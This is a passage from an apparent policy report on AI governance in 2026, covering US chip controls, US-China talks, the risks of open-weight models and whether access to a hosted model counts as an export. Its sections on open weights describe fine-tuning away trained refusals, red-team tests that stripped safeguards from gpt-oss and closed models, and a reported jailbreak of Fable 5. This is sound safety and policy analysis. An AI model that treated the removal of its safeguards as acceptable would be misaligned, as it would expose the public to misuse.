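A Chinese developer could therefore still train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days without anyone needing a licence. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the same chips would take more than ten years. The rule makes training at the frontier much harder but allows the smaller runs that MIRI's draft would ban.

The rule also seems to restrict training more than use. Chips have to exchange data constantly during most large training runs, so the developer needs them in one place or in linked sites. Copies of a finished model can answer requests independently, so a company could apparently rent just under the limit at several unconnected data centres and serve customers from all of them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) predicts that the threshold and the method for adding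 up linked sites will be key subjects of public comments, which can be submitted until 19 January 2027.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the American government sees a higher risk that chips will be passed on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for some approved companies. In the five countries, companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers send monthly reports, so a Malaysian operator needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one.

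This is a concrete example of the fairness objection, though the five governments can improve their position. BIS will consider how effective a country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, which resembles Belfield's idea of rewarding good conduct. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department may also respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or by adding organisations to its Entity List, which subjects them to special export restrictions.

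Chinese companies have no comparable route. The rule covers them because of where they or their parent companies are based, so a developer that opened its laboratories to inspectors would still be covered. It could only hope that BIS would grant its supplier a licence after a case-by-case review. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the congressional committee, welcomed the rule for helping to protect "America's lead in the AI race". An outside developer that hears the rule described this way has little reason to think that safer behaviour would end its exclusion.

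The rule's legal basis is also open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, because nothing was shipped to the user. BIS also supported a bill to regulate remote access, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. It now says its 2023 rule always prohibited such rentals. A successful lawsuit could narrow the rule. Until courts decide, data centres that rented chips to Chinese companies in good faith may face claims over those rentals.

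### First reports of delay

Early evidence about the effects comes mostly from unnamed sources. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, describes delays at two Chinese developers, Z.AI and Moonshot AI. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation. The source also thought the chip rule could push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

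Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers overseas providers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person familiar with its operations expected that losing all its overseas computing would lengthen the usual six months between releases to twelve or more, with the next model, Kimi K4, arriving around the middle of 2027. That person also believed the capacity available in China could not make up for the loss.

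The rule was less than two weeks old when Reuters reported this, so the longer delays were forecasts. Z.AI had missed its planned date partly because of the defences against distillation, which predated the rule. Neither company had responded to requests for comment, and people close to them may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage. If other press reports are correct, some companies had already changed their behaviour. The Information reported that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million deal to use NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and the Financial Times reported that NVIDIA had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries.

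There are also signs of displacement. Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chip-makers about using their processors for training. Moving to Europe would not avoid the limit if the provider uses American chips, because the limit applies worldwide. Chinese processors would be outside American control, but Moonshot expects to lose six months, which suggests that it cannot easily switch to them.

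In late November, the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it perform as well as models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm the claim, restrictions on computing power will delay Chinese developers less than one would expect from their shortage of chips.

### What the United States and China have agreed

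The United States and China, which have the leading developers, have begun to talk but have not agreed to limit anything either is building. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which President Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". The White House also promised a channel for communicating about incidents, according to its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

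Trump ruled out more ambitious cooperation at the time. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he claimed the United States was at least a year ahead, refused to slow down and said he was "not looking to open it up". A country that believes it has such a lead will see little benefit in a treaty that freezes development, and China has little reason to accept one that preserves the American lead.

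On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to use their next meeting to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would help a later treaty, since its members would need a common way to decide which models are dangerous.

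Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans would be involved in any military decision made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

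That is a shared principle about military use, with no published definition of a "major" action and no means of checking compliance. The reported outcomes include no limit on training, no inspection of data centres and no common policy towards countries or companies outside the United States and China. Bessent also told CNBC that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the dispute. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the presidents are expected to meet again in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

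## What changes when model weights are published?

A developer that hosts a model can read requests, block harmful answers, close accounts and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it has none of these controls over copies running on other people's machines. Agreements and chip controls may affect who trains the next model, but they do not remove the copies people already have.

### What the developer gives up

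Logs help a provider discover misuse it did not expect. If one customer spends a week asking about power station control systems, staff can read the whole series of requests and judge whether the customer is an engineer or an attacker. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this for people who run it privately, and usually does not know who they are.

Hosted services often use separate software to filter requests and answers. That software is not part of the weights, so someone who downloads the model can run it without the filters. Account bans do not work either, because someone running the model privately does not need an account.

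The developer also becomes less able to correct mistakes. When people find a new way round the safeguards of a hosted model, the provider can fix the problem for every user at once. A developer that has published its weights can release a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. Deleting the original files achieves little because other copies would still be online, as *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible once a model with dangerous capabilities is public.

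Some control remains in practice, because many people use open-weight models through hosting companies that can keep logs and ban customers. These measures may catch careless users, but a determined user can choose a laxer host or run the model privately.

### Why trained refusals do not last

Anyone who has a model's published weights can fine-tune away its trained refusals. Refusal training changes how a model responds to certain requests but usually leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place, so removing the refusals takes far less work than teaching the model the subject. Özcan and colleagues warn that people who fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose may accidentally weaken its safeguards, and that standard tests often fail to detect the change.

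*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, an open-weight model it was preparing to release. After further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its performance on general tests. AISI got the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro to attempt hacking tasks without retraining it. The model occasionally refused, but complied when the testers persisted.

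### How far open models trail closed ones

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Governments care about it because it is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before a new capability becomes available without the provider's safeguards.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model then available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if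 it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples.

That rule is generous, since a model that loses 19 comparisons out of 20 still counts as level. If the open model must have the higher central estimate, the lag rises to six months. The average difference in scores suggests an even longer lag. It was 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

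Epoch AI says its method may understate the gap between open-weight and closed models for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because open-weight developers work harder to raise scores on public tests. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the comparison excludes them. The gap also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture at different stages of assembly.

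AISI measured only hacking ability and tested two Chinese models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short cybersecurity tasks, ranging from beginner exercises to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. It also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

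| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, generous rule | Best available each day | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's index, stricter rule | Best available each day | 6 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture test | Leading open-weight models | About 7 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI's network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
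| AISI's network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |

AISI summarises its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, which fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, DeepSeek's model did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such tests and the simulated company had no staff trying to stop the attack. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so their true ability is probably slightly higher than measured.

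The two organisations also disagree about the trend. AISI's estimate of the lag has fallen from the 6 to 10 months that its internal tests showed through most of 2025. Epoch AI's average has risen slightly from the three months it reported for January 2023 to October 2025. An earlier Epoch AI report, which Özcan and colleagues cite, put the lag at 5 to 22 months depending on the task. Because estimates vary so much between methods, a change of a month or two is weak evidence of a trend.

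Any measured lag also covers only cases where open-weight models have already caught up. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The measured lag of 4 to 7 months does not predict how long open-weight developers will take to match these two models.

### Building protection into the weights

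A developer that cannot rely on refusals might keep the dangerous subject out of the model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out hazardous biology. They compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, and looked at how much fine-tuning it took to restore the missing knowledge.

Later researchers have mostly treated filtering the pretraining data as the best protection available. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that strict filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing to undo than safeguards added after the main training. The study itself covers models that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Leaving out viral proteins made these models worse at predicting viral proteins without harming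 their performance on other proteins, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models, up to 3 billion parameters. The study still describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) disputes the result of *Deep Ignorance*, because in its tests the filtered model's advantage could shrink or disappear depending on how the attack was set up.

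In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second defence to filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of four sizes. They removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. During training, after every 50 ordinary steps, they also made one adjustment to make the model worse at predicting medical text. To test the protection, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it could predict unseen papers as well as a model trained on all the data. The table shows how many tokens (words or parts of words) this took. "Unlearning" means an attempt to remove the knowledge after training.

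| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and later unlearning | Filtering and suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

For the largest model, suppression made the attack about 20 times longer than filtering alone, but the attack still took only 2.09 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20 billion for the largest, so the attacker needed about 0.01% as much text as the developer. At the end of a longer attack, the model with suppression still did worse on medical questions than the one with filtering alone. It also lost some ability in biology, the neighbouring subject that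 the researchers wanted to preserve.

The growing advantage of filtering training data at larger model sizes is promising, but the most capable open-weight models have more than a trillion parameters, and the trend may not continue over a thousandfold increase in size. Weak filtering may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without this reduction. Strict filtering would also take useful knowledge away from biologists and doctors. It is probably even less suitable for preventing hacking, because knowledge of how programs fail also helps a model repair them.

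### Testing the version an attacker could make

Fine-tuning can change a model so much that testing only the version the developer intends to release may be misleading. Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before OpenAI published it. They imagined a skilled attacker who had a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, trained it further on biology and let it search the web. They gave a separate version extra training in hacking.

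The researchers compared the biology version of the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and lower on the other three. It remained well below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. On further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than an open-weight model from DeepSeek. The hacking version was also weaker than o3.

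OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add only a little to the biological risk from existing open models, and this helped it decide to go ahead. The researchers had not given the other open models the same extra training, so the true difference was probably smaller. A developer assessing its own product has a reason to conclude that the added risk is small, though this test was stricter than the usual check of how often a model refuses. The result also applies only to a model from 2025, so a developer would have to repeat the work for each more capable release.

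### Judging the added risk

Wallace and colleagues measured marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, existing open models and ordinary tools. A model that gives dangerous advice may add very little risk if the same advice is easy to find elsewhere. The result depends on what the evaluator compares the model with, as the hacking ability of Kimi K3 shows.

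Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Four days earlier, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had released the results of a joint test of the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with leading American closed models and with GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking.

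Kimi K3 was a clear advance on GLM-5.2. It scored 32% on a test of exploiting known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on an AISI test network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Attackers could therefore use a more capable freely available model than before against a small company with poor security.

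Kimi K3, whose weights were published, looked much weaker than the best closed models. The closed models averaged 28.5 steps on the same network. In the browser test, they achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 out of 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did.

But UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Kimi K3 gives criminals little that they lacked if they can easily get round the closed models' safeguards, but it may give them a great deal if those safeguards work. An estimate of marginal risk would therefore need to compare Kimi K3 with the closed models as people can actually use them.

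In defence of open models, R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access to one company's model controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily and who has to look for another way. But making a capability harder to use can still prevent harm, because some attackers lack the patience or skill to find another way. A senior engineer at Z.AI argues that hardware requirements have a similar effect, since most people cannot run the largest models at a threatening scale.

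Comparing each model only with its predecessor creates another problem. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps on the simulated network and Kimi K3 averaged 17. If the next open model managed 23 and the one after that 29, each release from Kimi K3 onward would have added only six steps. Each developer could say its release had changed little, although together the releases would have taken open models from a third of the attack to nearly all of it. Evaluators can avoid this by also comparing each model with what was openly available on a fixed date.

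### What openness provides

A fair account of marginal risk also has to include the benefits of a release. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone. Its staff can adapt the model to their work, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the hospital's copy. Researchers can examine and alter the weights, which AISI's staff need to do for some of their safety research. Open models can also be much cheaper to use, although this helps attackers too. At advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

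In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, weighed such benefits against marginal risks. It advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them for now.

Two years later, reports that American officials might ban the use of Chinese open models prompted Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July with more than 200 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. The signatories argue that open weights increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They acknowledge that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but say defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Closed models can also be stolen or fail in ways outsiders cannot see. Many signatories would benefit commercially, since wider use of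 open models increases demand for chips and rented computing.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that his company had never sought a ban on open-weight models. He agreed with the letter about access, competition and control, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He added that preventing American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to misuse them. This concession is somewhat more credible because Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from such a ban.

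Amodei disagrees that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter is more convincing about software, where one group's discovery of a flaw can lead to a repair that protects millions of users, though only if they install it before an attack. Amodei wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

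Open weights also give governments some independence from foreign suppliers. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, reports that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the United States briefly applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Z.AI advertised it as a model that any company could download and run without regard to borders. Chinese officials are also concerned about depending on American suppliers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains that Chinese government bodies, banks and armed forces can use a model offline on secret data only if they have the weights.

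Users of published weights still depend partly on the developer, though. Another Lawfare article compares Chinese open models with the subsidised telecommunications equipment that Chinese companies supplied to Ethiopia, which later struggled to regain bargaining power over a network it could not do without. A downloaded model keeps working if its developer stops publishing new ones, but within a year or so its users may be well behind and have no alternative.

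### Releasing in tiers

Most proposals for keeping these benefits and limiting the danger sort models into tiers. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks, and would restrict access to the others. Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University in China, proposes three levels. Developers would register basic models with a regulator. More advanced models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and models that affect national security would in principle stay closed. Another Chinese scholar, Huang Li, would forbid publishing any weights that could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems.

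A developer can open a restricted model at any time, but it cannot reverse that decision. If regulators wrongly keep a safe model closed for six months, people lose six months of its benefits, whereas the mistake of allowing a dangerous model to be public lasts for as long as anyone finds the copies useful. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the American security think tank CNAS, warns that regulators are likely to make some of these mistakes because they lack reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities.

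A sensible scheme would therefore start an advanced model in a restricted tier and require evidence of safety before its developer could publish the weights. That evidence should come from testing the most dangerous version an attacker could plausibly make, as in OpenAI's study. The scheme should also leave a safety margin for later techniques that make old models more capable.

The middle tiers need careful design. If a developer gives weights to a few hundred approved researchers, one leak can make them public, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. The developer could instead let researchers study and fine-tune the model on its own machines. This would limit some kinds of research, but the developer could still withdraw access.

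Waiting to publish weights gives defenders time to repair software, but only until another developer publishes an equally capable model. A company that waits alone may lose customers without making anyone safer for long. Amodei acknowledges that compulsory tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might agree to tests for biological weapons risks because those weapons threaten China too.

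### What Chinese developers changed in late 2026

Several Chinese developers have begun to limit what they release. Ding and Anderson reported in Business Standard in November 2026 that Alibaba had released the latest version of its main Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.AI had taken a different approach in August. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, it reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

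The releases by Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot followed a government proposal in October to control exports of some AI technology. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) says the proposal could limit foreign access to the weights of the most advanced Chinese models. The timing suggests that the three companies were preparing for new rules. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave a safety reason, saying that models' abilities in hacking, and soon in biology, would reach a point where they could do real harm.

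Alibaba's decision is harder to interpret because the company had kept some leading models closed before anyone knew of a plan for controls. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of an internal dispute in January 2026, when technical staff wanted to publish weights in full and managers were more concerned about income from hosted access. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* also attributes an earlier closed release to company strategy, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI continued to publish their models afterwards. Commercial motives and official pressure may now both be pushing Alibaba towards closed releases.

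Other companies have more to lose by closing their models. A manager at Z.AI told an interviewer in 2025 that a Chinese developer had to be open to enter the American market, because customers there would not accept its hosted service. Reducing a model's hacking abilities allows such a company to keep publishing. People can easily undo the change if the company only trained the model to refuse, but they will probably need more effort if it left the relevant material out of the original training. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing material on cyberattacks a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but says that no current method can eliminate the risk.

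In a comment titled *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS's Vivek Chilukuri called the draft controls a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open-weight models. Chinese companies supply practically all the up-to-date open language models, so foreign users would be affected quickly if more of these companies followed Alibaba. The new restrictions would not affect models that people have already downloaded, including Kimi K3, which would keep its hacking abilities.

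## Is giving someone access to a model an export?

Governments wrote their export laws for goods, documents and files that cross a border. A hosted model stays on the provider's machines, and only requests and answers cross the border. Officials who want to keep such a model from foreigners must decide what, if anything, the provider has exported. The United States and China have tried three definitions since January 2025. An American rule listed model weights as a controlled item. An American order then covered any foreign use of two named models. A Chinese draft covers transfers of weights and technical know-how, but not most hosted use.

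### Weights as the controlled item

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered model weights as well as chips. It added entry 4E091 to the US control list for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. An exporter would generally have needed a licence to send such weights abroad.

Weights fit export law better than anything else about a model because, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, they are the technology itself. A control on weights does not affect ordinary users of a hosted model, who never receive them, but it can affect the developer's own staff. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as exporting it, so a company might need a licence before a foreign researcher could work on its model. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out some of the people needed to fix a model's security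 problems.

Accounts of what happened to the rule differ. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates its repeal to May 2025, when BIS, the American export control agency, announced it. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) said a year later that BIS was "currently" not enforcing the entry on weights, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also describes a policy of non-enforcement. Both can be right if BIS announced the repeal but left the text in the regulations. Either way, developers have had nothing to comply with, though an administration could revive an existing entry faster than it could write a new one.

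### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence to export its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere in the world. This included foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under American export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad.

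An IP address may show which country a user is in, but not their citizenship. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the danger was. A tester, reportedly from Amazon, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable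 hacking abilities. If Anthropic's description was accurate, the order did little to keep the capability from foreigners, who could use a competitor's model instead.

Commerce partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, it allowed "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence, and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not mention Fable 5, the model for ordinary customers.

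Around 30 June, Commerce withdrew the order altogether, less than four weeks after the restrictions began. A trade bulletin from a Shenzhen government agency, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), listed the withdrawal on 6 July.

The government had meanwhile obtained a similar result without an export order. According to Mayer Brown, another developer announced on 26 June that it would release its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were. A voluntary arrangement lets the developer choose users it can identify, which avoids the problem that forced Anthropic's shutdown, but it depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

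### Does a customer's question release the technology?

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, without public consultation, that a particular export needs a licence. The department cited two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation meant to keep American products from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Such services could plausibly use a model that finds software flaws, but the order covered every foreigner regardless of country, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

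Commerce also had to treat the models as "technology", which American export law defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Commerce did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The definition does mention "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to 1996 or earlier, long before AI models of this kind existed.

It is harder to say whether using a model amounts to receiving the technology inside it. When someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a "deemed export". For example, if an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a colleague in the same office who is an Indian citizen without US permanent residency, their company may have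 exported it to India.

This reasoning works for an employee who handles a model's weights, but poorly for a customer, who doesn't see the weights, source code or architecture. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Under its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, using cloud software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website when Commerce wrote to Anthropic.

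Commerce could argue that distillation makes a hosted model different from other cloud software, because the model's answers can pass on some of its abilities. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of distilling its models. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing the answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can work back from object code to something like the source code that programmers wrote, yet the rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of recovering source code does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model's answers one.

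The comparison is imperfect. Reverse-engineering object code is slow, while a developer can automate the questions it uses for distillation, so Commerce might reasonably say that distillation poses a much greater risk. But distillation takes a very large number of questions, and the order treated a foreigner who asked one question the same as a company that asked millions. A rule aimed at distillation would probably limit the volume and pattern of use instead of restricting users by nationality.

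Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory that treats the model's answer, not the model itself, as the controlled technology. If an answer contains information needed to build or use a controlled hacking tool, the provider has clearly released that information to the user. This theory would allow most foreign use to continue and direct attention to whether the provider's filters work. The order instead named the models themselves and stopped people from receiving answers that did not yet exist, which looks more like blocking potential access than controlling an actual release.

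In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority by extending export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. The bill is some evidence that BIS lacked this power, though legislators also pass bills to settle doubts about existing law. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule claiming a similar power over rented chips.

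The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so sanctions law is another possible basis for controlling access to models. But the statute behind those sanctions exempts "informational materials" from control, and a model's answers may qualify. The statute also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

A company called Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. The court does not appear to have published a ruling on that argument. Once Commerce withdrew the order, a judge had little left to block, so the case may never settle whether access is an export. Commerce could still send another developer a similar letter, and the same arguments would arise again.

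### What China proposes to control

In Announcement 48, published on 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide to the draft by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six AI technologies whose export would be banned and 17 that would need a licence.

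According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the prohibited entries include AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and high-performance agents for use in such systems. They also include large models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and then offered as services. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would need a licence.

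Under the training-data entries, a developer that trains a model on important data in China may need a licence to send the weights to a foreign customer, even if the data never leaves the country. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions. One is for important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other is for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, provided that the developer takes safety precautions, the model does not reproduce the important data, and that data has not substantially improved technical abilities in the field concerned.

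A separate restricted entry covers the core technology of leading models. Besides the weights, this includes important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for training a model or running it faster. A model falls under the entry if it meets any one of three tests:

- Training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
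- Its capabilities are at a "global leading level", which an official note defines as the world's top ten.

Press reports have sometimes combined these tests with the entry on training data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a restriction on models trained on important data that also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal, who set out the draft entry by entry, treat the data and capability tests as separate. Jincheng Tongda & Neal call the capability tests alternatives and add that a model excused under the data entry may still be covered because of its size. The difference matters for any new model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Before publication, its weights and training methods would need an export licence even if the developer had used no important data.

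The test based on training compute would have little immediate effect. ChinaTalk (2026) found no released Chinese model that had reached 10²⁶ FLOP by 20 October, and the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2×10²⁵. Four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

These large models need relatively little compute because of their design. Many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts", in which only a small part of the model works on each piece of text. The name of Alibaba's model indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, Alibaba would have to train it on about

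10²⁶ / (6 × 95×10⁹) ≈ 1.75×10¹⁴ tokens,

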